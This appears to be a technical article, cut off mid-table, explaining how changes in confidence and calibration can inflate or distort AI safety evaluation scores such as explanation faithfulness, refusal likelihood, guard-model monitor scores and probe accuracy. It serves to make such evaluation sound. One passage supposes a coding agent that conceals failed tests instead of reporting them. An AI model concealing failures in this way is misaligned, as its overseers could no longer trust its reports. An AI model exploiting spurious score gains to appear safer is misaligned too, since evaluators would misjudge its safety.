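# How changes in model confidence and calibration distort AI safety evaluation scores

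## How safety scores are built from output probabilities

AI safety evaluation measures whether an AI system behaves acceptably, such as whether it refuses to help with a crime, whether the reasons it gives for an answer are the real ones, or whether a filter around it catches dangerous text. Some of these measurements are counts, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refused. Many others start from probabilities. A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, computes a probability for each category. Evaluators like these probabilities because they are easy to obtain and show small changes that a count would miss.

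A score computed from output probabilities also depends on how confident the model is, so it can rise even when the safety property it is meant to measure hasn't changed. Recognising such a spurious gain requires a few technical concepts, most of them older than language models.

### From logits to probabilities

Suppose a guard model, a language model that screens text for harm, reads a message and must answer "safe" or "unsafe". Its last layer gives each answer a raw score, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to 1:

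pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of outcome k and pₖ is its probability. If "unsafe" has a logit of 3 and "safe" a logit of 1, their exponentials are about 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 22.8, gives probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

With two outcomes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, called the margin. Here the margin is 3 − 1 = 2, and logits of 103 and 101 would give the same probabilities. The margin equals the log-odds of one outcome against the other. In this example, the odds of "unsafe" are about 7.4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2. A margin of zero means the two outcomes are equally likely. Because margins have no upper limit but probabilities do, equal steps in margin produce very unequal steps in probability. Increasing the margin from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while increasing it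 from 4 to 5 raises the probability only from 0.982 to 0.993.

A temperature T is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. At temperature 2, the example's margin shrinks from 2 to 1 and the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. At temperature 0.5, the margin doubles to 4 and the probability rises to 0.98. Very high temperatures push all outcomes towards equal probability, and temperatures near zero put nearly all of it on the top outcome. The top outcome stays the same because dividing by a positive number keeps the larger logit larger. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature is the only linear adjustment of the logits with this guarantee. They also show that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect, so outside testers who see only probabilities can still apply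 a temperature.

Temperature controls how random a chatbot's text is. In evaluation, it also serves as a correction fitted to data.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to the outcome it favours, 0.88 in the example. For a language model, the evaluator has to choose which probability to use. On a multiple-choice test, only the tokens A, B, C and D matter, so the evaluator restricts the softmax to those four and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, as *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes. For a longer answer, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of all its tokens, but this lowers the score for long answers even when each token is likely. Ten tokens at 0.9 each, for example, give 0.35. The evaluator can also ask the model for a number, which is called its stated confidence.

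Restricting the softmax to the two label tokens hides how little probability the model may have assigned to them. Suppose the model assigns "unsafe" a probability of 0.06 and "safe" 0.02 over the full vocabulary, with the other 0.92 spread over unrelated tokens. The restricted softmax then gives "unsafe" a confidence of 0.75, even though the model was unlikely to produce either word.

Whether a confidence of 0.8 deserves to be read as an 80% chance is the question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level:

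P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

No finite test can check every value of p, so evaluators sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m, |Bₘ| is its size, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the bin's predictions that were correct, and conf is their average confidence. Suppose 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first has 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, and 48 are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The second has 40 predictions with an average confidence of 0.65, and 26 are correct, an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9%. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models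 for Reliable Content Moderation* that people typically regard an ECE above 10% as poor.

The formula takes absolute values, so overconfidence and underconfidence both raise the ECE. The result also depends somewhat on how predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues divide the range from 0 to 1 into 15 intervals of equal width, whereas Hao and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each bin.

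Calibration is separate from accuracy. A classifier that is right 95 times out of 100 but always reports a confidence of 0.55 is very accurate and has an ECE of 40%. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, note that a classifier which always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If 5% of messages are harmful, a detector that gives every message a 5% chance of harm has an ECE of zero, but it is useless because it gives harmful and harmless messages the same score.

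The standard fix for miscalibration is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues introduced for neural networks. The evaluator leaves the model unchanged and uses labelled examples it was not trained on to find the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer). Confident mistakes raise this average sharply, because a correct answer contributes 0.7 at probability 0.5 but 4.6 at probability 0.01. An overconfident model therefore gets a temperature above 1. Fitting this one number cut the ECE of one image classifier in Guo and colleagues' tests from 16.5% to 1.3%, and it cannot change accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same one-parameter adjustment to test whether a set of probabilities was calibrated.

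Some researchers choose the temperature that minimises the ECE directly. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, did this for Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, which had to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options, "a" and "b". Using the logits of those two tokens, they arrived at a temperature of 3.3. This is a large correction, since it reduces a logit margin of 5 to about 1.5 and so lowers the confidence from 0.993 to 0.82. A fitted temperature works less well when the data it is applied to differ from the data used to fit it.

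### Ranking, thresholds and error rates

The base-rate detector fails at discrimination, the ability to give harmful cases higher scores than harmless ones. The ten texts below, four harmful and six harmless, show how evaluators measure discrimination. The third column shows a detector's probability that each text is harmful, and the last column shows the same probabilities at temperature 2.

| Text | Truth | Score | Score at temperature 2 |
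|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmful | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| B | harmful | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| C | harmless | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| D | harmful | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| E | harmless | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| F | harmful | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| G | harmless | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| H | harmless | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| I | harmless | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| J | harmless | 0.05 | 0.19 |

Pairing every harmful text with every harmless one gives 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The harmful text scores higher in 21 of them; the exceptions are D against C, and F against both C and E. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is this share, 21/24 = 0.875. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

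A deployed detector needs a threshold to decide which texts to flag. At 0.75, it flags A, B and C. A and B are two of the four harmful texts, so the true-positive rate is 50%. C is one of the six harmless texts, perhaps a news report about a poisoning, so the false-positive rate is 17%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all four harmful texts but adds a second false alarm, which raises the rates to 100% and 33%. A threshold and its two error rates are together called an operating point. The AUROC summarises the ranking across all possible thresholds, but it doesn't show which one a deployed detector uses.

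Deployers often start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a rule in which deployers score a collection of harmless prompts, then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, 1% or 5%, scores above it. If one false alarm in six is acceptable, a threshold of 0.65 works for the toy set and catches three of the four harmful texts. Engineers call this step "calibrating the threshold", which can be confusing because a detector can meet its false-alarm limit exactly and still be poorly calibrated, with half of its predictions at 0.9 wrong.

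The temperature column shows why ranking and probability need separate measures. Every score has moved towards 0.5, but the order of the ten texts is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.875. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves the general case. Applying a strictly increasing function to all the scores doesn't change which text in each pair scores higher, so the AUROC cannot change. A badly miscalibrated classifier can therefore have an excellent AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) also notes.

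Temperature can still change error rates at a fixed threshold. With the threshold still at 0.75, text C now scores 0.67 and is no longer flagged, while A and B still are. The false-positive rate drops from 17% to zero with no loss of true positives. A tester who looked only at those two rates would record an improvement, although the detector separates harmful from harmless texts exactly as well as before. At a threshold of 0.5, neither rate would have changed, because with two outcomes temperature never moves a score across 0.5. Scores can also all shift in the same direction, for instance after a developer updates the model underneath a detector. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observe that adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but can push harmless prompts over the threshold.

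With three or more outcomes, temperature still preserves the order of outcomes within one input, but it can reverse the order of confidence between two inputs. Suppose one input has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher confidence, but at temperature 0.5 the confidences become 0.51 and 0.63. The order reverses because the first input's top two probabilities are nearly equal, while the second's top probability is well above the other two. A change of temperature can therefore alter the AUROC of a score that draws on a whole vocabulary, but not that of a two-way "safe" or "unsafe" score.

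### Where a probability enters each score

**Faithfulness** is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. One common test, comprehensiveness, deletes the words that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the probability of the original prediction falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) writes it as s(x) − s(x without R), where s is the score of the originally predicted class and R is the set of marked words. If deletion lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.30. A companion test, sufficiency, keeps only the marked words, and *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026) explains that a small fall is good in this case. Both scores measure only changes in probability.

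**Refusal likelihood** measures a model's tendency to decline a request, usually before the model has written anything. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) sums the probabilities of first tokens such as "Sorry" and "Cannot", and *Steering to Say No* (2026) takes the log-odds of such tokens against the rest of the vocabulary. Other versions use longer openings. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses the log-probability of "I can't", and *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) sums the probabilities of a fixed list of stock refusals. None of these scores takes into account the reply that would follow the opening.

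**Accuracy under attack** is the share of inputs a model answers correctly after someone has altered them to cause mistakes. It depends only on the model's most probable answer to each input, so temperature cannot change it directly. The probabilities matter earlier, because many attacks search for damaging alterations by following changes in a loss computed from them.

A **monitor score** is the number a guard model or other detector gives a text for how harmful or suspicious it is. For guard models, Liu and colleagues describe the calculation from the start of this section, which applies the softmax only to the logits of the label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The score is therefore already a probability, and the detector raises an alarm when it passes a threshold.

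**Probe accuracy** measures how well a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Tehabsim and colleagues use a logistic regression probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability with the two-outcome version of the softmax. Accuracy is how often this probability falls on the correct side of a cut-off, usually 0.5. Because the probability comes from the probe, it can be badly calibrated even when the model's own probabilities are well calibrated.

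## When a change in confidence is a confound

Suppose a company fine-tunes a guard model, and the comprehensiveness score for the model's explanations rises from 0.12 to 0.25. Comprehensiveness is a measure of faithfulness: how much the model's probability falls when the evaluator deletes the words cited in an explanation. The higher score could mean that the explanations now pick out more of the words that matter. But fine-tuning may also have made the model less confident in all its answers, and that alone could double the score even if the explanations and decisions stayed the same.

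The argument against crediting the explanations has three premises:

1. Confidence can change while the measured property stays the same.
2. The score depends on confidence.
3. The comparison does not hold confidence fixed.

If all three are true of a comparison, the evaluator cannot attribute the difference in score to the property, because a change in confidence could have produced it. The property may still have improved, and may even account for most of the difference. To show that confidence caused the difference, the evaluator has to change confidence alone and measure how much of the difference that reproduces.

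### What moves confidence

The most direct test of the first premise keeps the answers fixed. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) did this with five open models and four question-answering datasets. Each model answered every question once, and a fixed rule marked the answer right or wrong. Kim and Kang then placed the same answer after different introductory texts and measured the average probability the model assigned to its tokens. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was the same in both cases because the answers were the same. Yet the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-and-dataset pairs when measured after the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 when measured after the original prompt.

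The new text also changed which answers got the higher scores. The AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.568 to 0.757 on average, and it rose in all 20 pairs. Uniform rescaling does not change AUROC, so no single temperature applied to these scores can undo the change. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction, and little came from the position of the answer.

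Stated confidence also changes with the prompt's wording, though less. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), two models rated the same answers again under equivalent prompts. The ratings moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 only because the prompt changed.

Safety evaluators often compare a model before and after training, so fine-tuning matters more to them than prompt wording. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracks six models through fine-tuning on translation, question answering and mathematics, and checks whether confidence and answer quality moved together on each test item. It measures confidence as the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. In 13 of the 18 model-and-dataset pairs, more items gained confidence while losing quality than the reverse. For Llama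 3.1-8B on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, 51% of items gained confidence while losing quality, and 12% did the reverse. Flan-T5 was the exception, and on translation 80% of its items lost confidence while gaining quality.

The changes from one epoch (a pass through the training data) to the next come closer to supporting the premise. When BART, a small older model, was trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems, confidence rose in 63% of cases, but the answer improved in only 1.6%. The cases without improvement include every answer that stayed exactly as wrong as before. One likely reason for the rise in confidence is that fine-tuning concentrates probability on text that resembles the training examples, whether or not it is correct. The study found that confidence rises with similarity to the training data on some datasets, but the link is weak.

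Two details limit what an evaluator can conclude from this study. Confidence scores based on agreement between repeated outputs tended to move the other way, towards underconfidence, so one training run can raise one kind of confidence and lower another. The argument depends on which kind is used in the safety score. Also, the study's main result is that "calibration" got worse in 112 of 216 configurations and better in 104, but "calibration" here means how well confidence ranks outputs by quality, not whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Still, with a split this even, an evaluator could not have safely assumed either direction in advance.

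New test data can also change a model's confidence, and the size of the change depends on what is new about the data. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, 2026) trained image classifiers to recognise broad categories and tested them on subtypes absent from training, such as unfamiliar species within a known order. On one dataset, the accuracy of a standard network, ResNet-50, fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, while its mean confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

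To find out whether any loss of accuracy would have had this effect, Su and colleagues damaged images of the familiar subtypes in 15 ways, each at five severities. For each kind of damage, they interpolated to the severity that reduced accuracy as much as the unseen subtypes did. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points under damage and by 9.9 points under unseen subtypes, and it fell further under damage on every dataset. Accuracy, the property of interest here, fell by the same amount in both conditions, but judging the harm by the loss of confidence would make the damaged images seem about 75% worse. The comparison covers only ResNet-50, and on the species dataset only three kinds of damage could be made mild enough to match the accuracy loss.

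The evidence on longer reasoning is messier. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning beyond some point makes models overconfident. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning and asked it each time how confident it was. Adding their reported gap to their reported accuracy gives the mean stated confidence:

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Gap |
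|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 |
| Light | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 |
| Medium | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 |
| Heavy | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 |

The data do not show that longer reasoning causes overconfidence. The model was most overconfident with no reasoning and least overconfident with the most reasoning. The gap between its confidence and accuracy widened only from light to medium reasoning, mainly because accuracy fell. The reported ECEs, between 0.015 and 0.104, can't be right, because ECE averages the absolute gaps within bins and so can't be smaller than the overall gap, which is at least 0.245 in every row. Only 42% of responses across the study's two models contained a usable answer and confidence.

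*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) provides better evidence on a slightly different question, which is how reasoning affects a model's estimates of other people's confidence rather than its confidence in its own answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated how confident climate scientists were in statements from their own reports. As its thinking budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its average overestimate rose from 6% to 21.3%. Accuracy rose and then fell, and was 41.7% both with no thinking and with the largest budget.

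Reasoning could plausibly raise the probability of the answer tokens even when the answer is wrong. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has usually reached a conclusion, which makes the answer tokens easy to predict. Their probability then measures how well the answer agrees with the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is right. In one example, confidence in a wrong measurement rose as the reasoning approached that measurement. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the effect, since longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence on average.

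Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in text in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. On a set of science questions, step-by-step prompting cut the entropy (spread) of Llama-3.1-8B's answer probabilities by 72%. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 97.7%, so some of the added confidence was justified. But the probabilities became less useful for spotting errors, with AUROC falling from 0.860 to 0.774. With the same prompting, a version of Llama trained on another model's reasoning had even lower entropy but only 87.9% accuracy.

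The relation between confidence and correctness can even reverse. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) used a linear formula that combined six signals to pick out correct answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the weight on the answer token's log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with reasoning on. With reasoning on, a higher answer-token probability thus counted against the answer, given the other five signals. Stated confidence can be more reliable. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that models trained to reason state their confidence more accurately than comparable models without that training, though forcing them to think for longer does not necessarily help further. The claim that reasoning causes overconfidence is therefore too broad, since it has good support for answer-token probabilities but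 much less for stated confidence.

### How a score responds

The second premise follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose a guard model favours "unsafe" over "safe" by a margin of 4, and deleting the words that an explanation names reduces the margin to 1. The table shows how comprehensiveness varies when only the temperature changes.

| Temperature | Margin before and after | Probability before and after | Probability drop | Relative margin drop |
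|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 → 2 | 0.9997 → 0.881 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 → 1 | 0.982 → 0.731 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 → 0.25 | 0.731 → 0.562 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

The model answers "unsafe" in all six cases, and the explanation lists the same words each time. But raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 doubles the score, which is the improvement the company wanted to report.

The score then falls again at temperature 4. Both probabilities approach 1 at low temperatures and 0.5 at high temperatures, so the difference between them is small at either extreme. In this example the drop is largest, about 0.27, near a temperature of 1.4. Greater confidence can therefore raise or lower the score, depending on the starting margins, and an evaluator who suspects a spurious gain has to work out the direction in each case.

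The relative margin drop in the last column, (4 − 1)/4, is 0.75 at every temperature because temperature divides both margins by the same amount. But it changes when confidence shifts by a constant. Suppose a new system prompt adds 2 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every text. The margins become 6 and 3, and the relative drop falls to 0.5. The plain difference between the margins is still 3, but it varies with temperature, from 6 at temperature 0.5 to 0.75 at temperature 4. Neither measure corrects for both kinds of change. Changes like the one Kim and Kang produced, which reorder the answers, can't be described by a single temperature or a single constant.

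Measures of social bias can show the same dependence. The BBQ benchmark asks questions that invite stereotyped answers, and evaluators can score either the answer a model ranks first or the probabilities it assigns to all the answers. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) reports that a model called Jev had a bias score on questions about physical appearance of +2.7 by probability and +0.1 by first choice, even counting only answers with a confidence of at least 0.7. Most of the +2.7 is not reflected in the model's first choices, so a change in confidence could raise or lower it without changing any of those choices. It may well still reflect a real leaning that the first choices hide. For two other models, the gap between the scoring methods had the opposite sign, so subtracting a fixed correction from every model's score would not help.

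Changing the temperature does not affect the AUROC of a binary detector, or accuracy when the model always gives its most probable answer. A spurious gain in either score must therefore have another cause.

### What the comparison holds fixed

Whether the third premise is true depends on what the evaluator compares. Two explanations of the same prediction by the same model start from the same probability, so the one that lowers the margin further gets the higher comprehensiveness at any temperature. This ordering is not guaranteed in comparisons between two models, two training stages or two prompts, where a difference in confidence can change which one scores higher.

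Comparisons based on averages over many texts are less reliable, even within one model. Suppose method A finds the important words only in one text, where it cuts the margin from 8 to 2, and method B finds them only in another, where it cuts the margin from 1 to 0. At temperature 1, B has the higher average drop in probability, 0.12 against 0.06. At temperature 4, A has the higher average, 0.13 against 0.03. Confidence determines how much each text counts, and so which method scores higher, even though it is the same for both methods and so isn't a confound in the usual sense.

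When confidence differs, an evaluator can match cases with similar confidence or subtract the part of the score that confidence predicts. Matching only average confidence is not enough, because confidence does not affect the score linearly. For example, a model that is 75% sure of every answer has the same mean confidence as one that is 50% sure of half its answers and certain of the rest, but deleting words will affect their probabilities quite differently.

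*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) makes such an adjustment for another variable, length. It examines a popular method for choosing among several attempts at a mathematics problem, which scores each attempt by the lowest average token confidence in any stretch of 2,048 tokens. On two benchmarks, the score's AUROC for identifying correct attempts was 0.585 and 0.625. After Mallappa removed the part of the score that length predicts, the AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, no better than guessing.

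That adjustment alone shows only that the score and length share the same information. To test the cause, Mallappa varied how much of each attempt the score covered and kept everything else the same. Extending the stretch from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens lowered the score by 0.74 on the harder benchmark. When Mallappa shuffled the token confidences within the same attempts, which kept every value but removed the slow drift, the score fell by only 0.15. The minimum of a slowly drifting series falls as the series gets longer, whatever the quality of the reasoning. The equivalent experiment for a confidence confound is to change only the temperature and measure how much of the original difference appears.

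### When confidence carries a real improvement

The most serious objection to holding confidence fixed is that it may remove a real effect. A guard model that has learned to recognise more poisons will be surer about messages that mention them. If an evaluator compares it with its predecessor only on messages where both are equally sure, the comparison leaves out much of what the newer model has learned.

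In causal terms, confidence would then be a mediator, a variable through which a cause produces its effect. The two possibilities are:

- **Confound:** training changes the property, and separately changes confidence, which changes the score.
- **Mediator:** training changes the property, the property changes confidence, and confidence changes the score.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines written reasoning as faithful if the prompt affects the answer through it. If someone changes the prompt but forces the model to keep its old reasoning, a perfectly faithful model will give its old answer. The unchanged answer doesn't show that the prompt has no influence, because keeping the old reasoning blocks that influence.

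Adjusting for confidence cannot distinguish between the two diagrams, because the difference in score should shrink or disappear under both. An evaluator who finds that a gain vanishes at equal confidence has therefore not shown that the gain was spurious. Showing that requires measuring the property separately, for example by counting the poisons the model misses.

There is good evidence that changes in confidence often carry information about accuracy. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) tests ways to predict the accuracy of image classifiers on new data without labels. Assuming that accuracy would not change gave an average error of 23 percentage points, and using average confidence as the estimate gave 9.2. A regression on the change in average confidence between the old and new data, fitted on artificially altered images, reduced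 the error to 5.0. *CALIBER* (2026), which describes a method for training models to state calibrated confidence, also reports that confidence rises more after reasoning for right answers than for wrong ones.

However, the prediction fails in the cases that worry safety evaluators. Guillory and colleagues' method had an average error of 38.9 points on images that other researchers had selected to fool classifiers. For the ResNet-50 in Su and colleagues' study, reading the fall in confidence on unseen subtypes directly as a fall in accuracy would have predicted a loss of 11 points, but the real loss was 30. Confidence can also track something other than what an evaluator wants to measure. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, answers that flipped when the order changed had lower confidence than stable ones in 79 of 82 comparisons. But confident answers usually had higher bias scores for one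 family of models, and lower ones for Jev.

The pattern of the change can partly show whether a model has learned something or only become more confident. Suppose that training raises the margin for "unsafe" from 1 to 3 on harmful messages and leaves it at −3 on harmless ones. Lowering the temperature enough to triple the first margin would also have tripled the second, to −9. The change therefore can't be sharpening alone, and the model seems to have learned something about harmful messages. But Kim and Kang's prompts shifted confidence in some answers more than others without changing any of the answers, so an uneven change is only suggestive evidence of learning.

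The objection shows that evaluators should not always hold confidence fixed, but it does not show that the company's result is valid. If the company claims that better explanations raised the score by changing confidence, it needs separate evidence that the explanations got better, because the disputed score can't establish that.

### When a probability is a rate of behaviour

A second objection is that a change in probability is already a change in behaviour wherever a system samples its outputs. Suppose a coding agent sees a test fail and either reports the failure or conceals it. It conceals 1.8% of failures when the margin in favour of reporting is 4, and 27% when the margin is 1. Over ten independent failures, the chance of at least one concealment rises from 17% to 96%. Reporting is the more probable action at both margins, but no one responsible for the agent would call the difference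 an artefact. The same applies when a model samples whether to refuse.

This is right, so an evaluator has to specify the property being measured. If it is how often the deployed agent conceals failures, the agent's confidence is part of the property, and the first premise fails. But if it is whether the agent can distinguish reporting from concealment, the margin may shrink without any loss of that ability, just as a higher sampling temperature makes an agent less reliable without reducing its knowledge.

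But the objection applies only to probabilities that the system samples from. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the average token probability of 0.149 was measured for an answer after a prompt that had not produced it. When a threshold turns a guard model's score into an alarm, the model never samples between its two labels. An agent that always takes its most probable action makes the same report whether the margin is 4 or 1. Comprehensiveness is even further from behaviour, because one of its two probabilities is computed on a text with words removed, which no user sent.

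### Ceilings, accuracy and formatting

A **ceiling effect** occurs when a score has no room left to rise. It usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one, as a confound does. Deleting words that lower the margin by 3 reduces the probability by 0.25 if the margin starts at 4, but by only 0.006 if it starts at 8. Hiremath and Hiremath's table also has a ceiling, because mean stated confidence was already 0.954 without reasoning. It could rise by at most 0.046, so changes in the gap between confidence and accuracy had to come almost entirely from accuracy.

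An **accuracy difference** can make two models look differently calibrated even when they express confidence in the same way. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows this with two imaginary models that have the same distributions of confidence on right answers and on wrong ones. Suppose both always give 0.9 when right and 0.6 when wrong. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then 0.1 for right answers and 0.6 for wrong ones. If one model is right 90% of the time, its ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15. If the other is right 60% of the time, its ECE is 0.30, twice as high only because it makes more mistakes. Matching the two on confidence would compare the wrong cases, since they differ in how often they are right.

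A **formatting artefact** comes from the layout of the text. For example, Garcia (2026) found in *The Last Word Often Wins* that deleting only the line with the final answer made a small model about 19 times less sensitive to errors in the last steps of its reasoning.

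## Faithfulness of explanations that point to parts of the input

When a classifier labels a film review as negative, an explanation might highlight the words "dull" and "lifeless". Feature attribution methods produce such highlights by giving every word an importance score and picking the highest-scoring words. The usual tests of whether the model relied on those words are comprehensiveness, which removes them, and sufficiency, which removes everything else.

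### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let p(x) be the probability of the original prediction given the full text x, and let R be the highlighted words. One common way to write the two scores is:

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R))

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R alone))

Higher scores are better for both. Some authors leave out the "1 −" and report sufficiency as the drop in probability, in which case lower is better. In the earlier example, deletion lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, so comprehensiveness is 0.30. If the highlight alone gives a probability of 0.85, sufficiency is 0.95.

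Both scores depend on how far the probability could have fallen. A classifier that gives "negative" a probability of 0.80 even for an empty text has little to lose when words disappear. To allow for this, some evaluators divide by the fall that an empty input causes:

normalised comprehensiveness = max(0, p(x) − p(x without R)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

normalised sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(x) − p(R alone)) / (p(x) − p(empty))

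If the empty input gives a probability of 0.50, the divisor is 0.40. Normalised comprehensiveness is then 0.75 and normalised sufficiency is 0.88.

### Higher scores on unfamiliar text

In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) used the normalised scores to test whether explanations stay faithful when a model meets unfamiliar text. They trained six classifiers from BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Three classified text as positive or negative, with one each for single sentences from film reviews (SST), whole film reviews (IMDB) and Yelp reviews. The other three classified Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments as positive, neutral or negative. They tested each classifier on test data from its own dataset and two others, for a total of 12 out-of-domain tests.

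Chrysostomou and Aletras compared five attribution methods. Attention uses the weights with which the model combines information from different words. Scaled attention multiplies those weights by their gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each weight. Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLift work from the numerical representations of the words. They also gave words random importance scores as a baseline. For every method, they erased or kept only the highest-scoring 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the results.

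The classifiers did worse on unfamiliar text in all 12 tests, and the authors expected the explanations to do worse too. In many cases the faithfulness scores rose instead. But the scores for random highlights often rose as well, and random highlights cannot have become more faithful. Subtracting the random score from each method's score shows how much of the improvement belongs to the method:

| Classifier, method and score | Test data | Method | Random | Excess |
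|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, DeepLift, comprehensiveness | Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| | SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Yelp, scaled attention, sufficiency | Yelp | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| | SST | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| | IMDB | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| SST, scaled attention, comprehensiveness | SST | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| | IMDB | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

DeepLift's comprehensiveness for the Yelp classifier rose by 31% on SST and 44% on IMDB, but its lead over random highlighting didn't change. Scaled attention's sufficiency on SST rose by 0.13, while its lead fell by more than half. The raw score can also hide a difference, as on IMDB, where scaled attention's sufficiency rose only from 0.32 to 0.34 but its lead grew from 0.09 to 0.16.

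The Yelp classifier is not an isolated case. DeepLift's comprehensiveness rose in 8 of the 12 out-of-domain tests, but its excess rose in only two of those eight, and in both of them DeepLift still did no better than random. Scaled attention did much better. Its comprehensiveness beat the random score in every test, and for the SST classifier its lead grew from 0.20 to 0.31 on IMDB. (The published scores have two decimals, so each excess could be off by 0.01.)

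Chrysostomou and Aletras called the raw increases misleading and recommended trusting a method on unfamiliar text only if it beats random highlighting. That advice is sound whatever caused the increases. The scores for random highlighting show that something other than the choice of words raised the results. Confidence is one possible cause, but the study did not isolate it.

### How normalising brings confidence back in

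A change in confidence does not cancel out of the normalised formulas, even though their three probabilities come from the same model. In the earlier example, deleting the highlight cuts a margin from 4 to 1. Here we also assume that deleting random words leaves a margin of 3, and that the empty input leaves the model undecided, with a margin of 0. The table shows what happens when only the temperature changes.

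| Temperature | Comprehensiveness | Normalised | Normalised, minus random | Normalised, divided by random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 56 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 8.5 |
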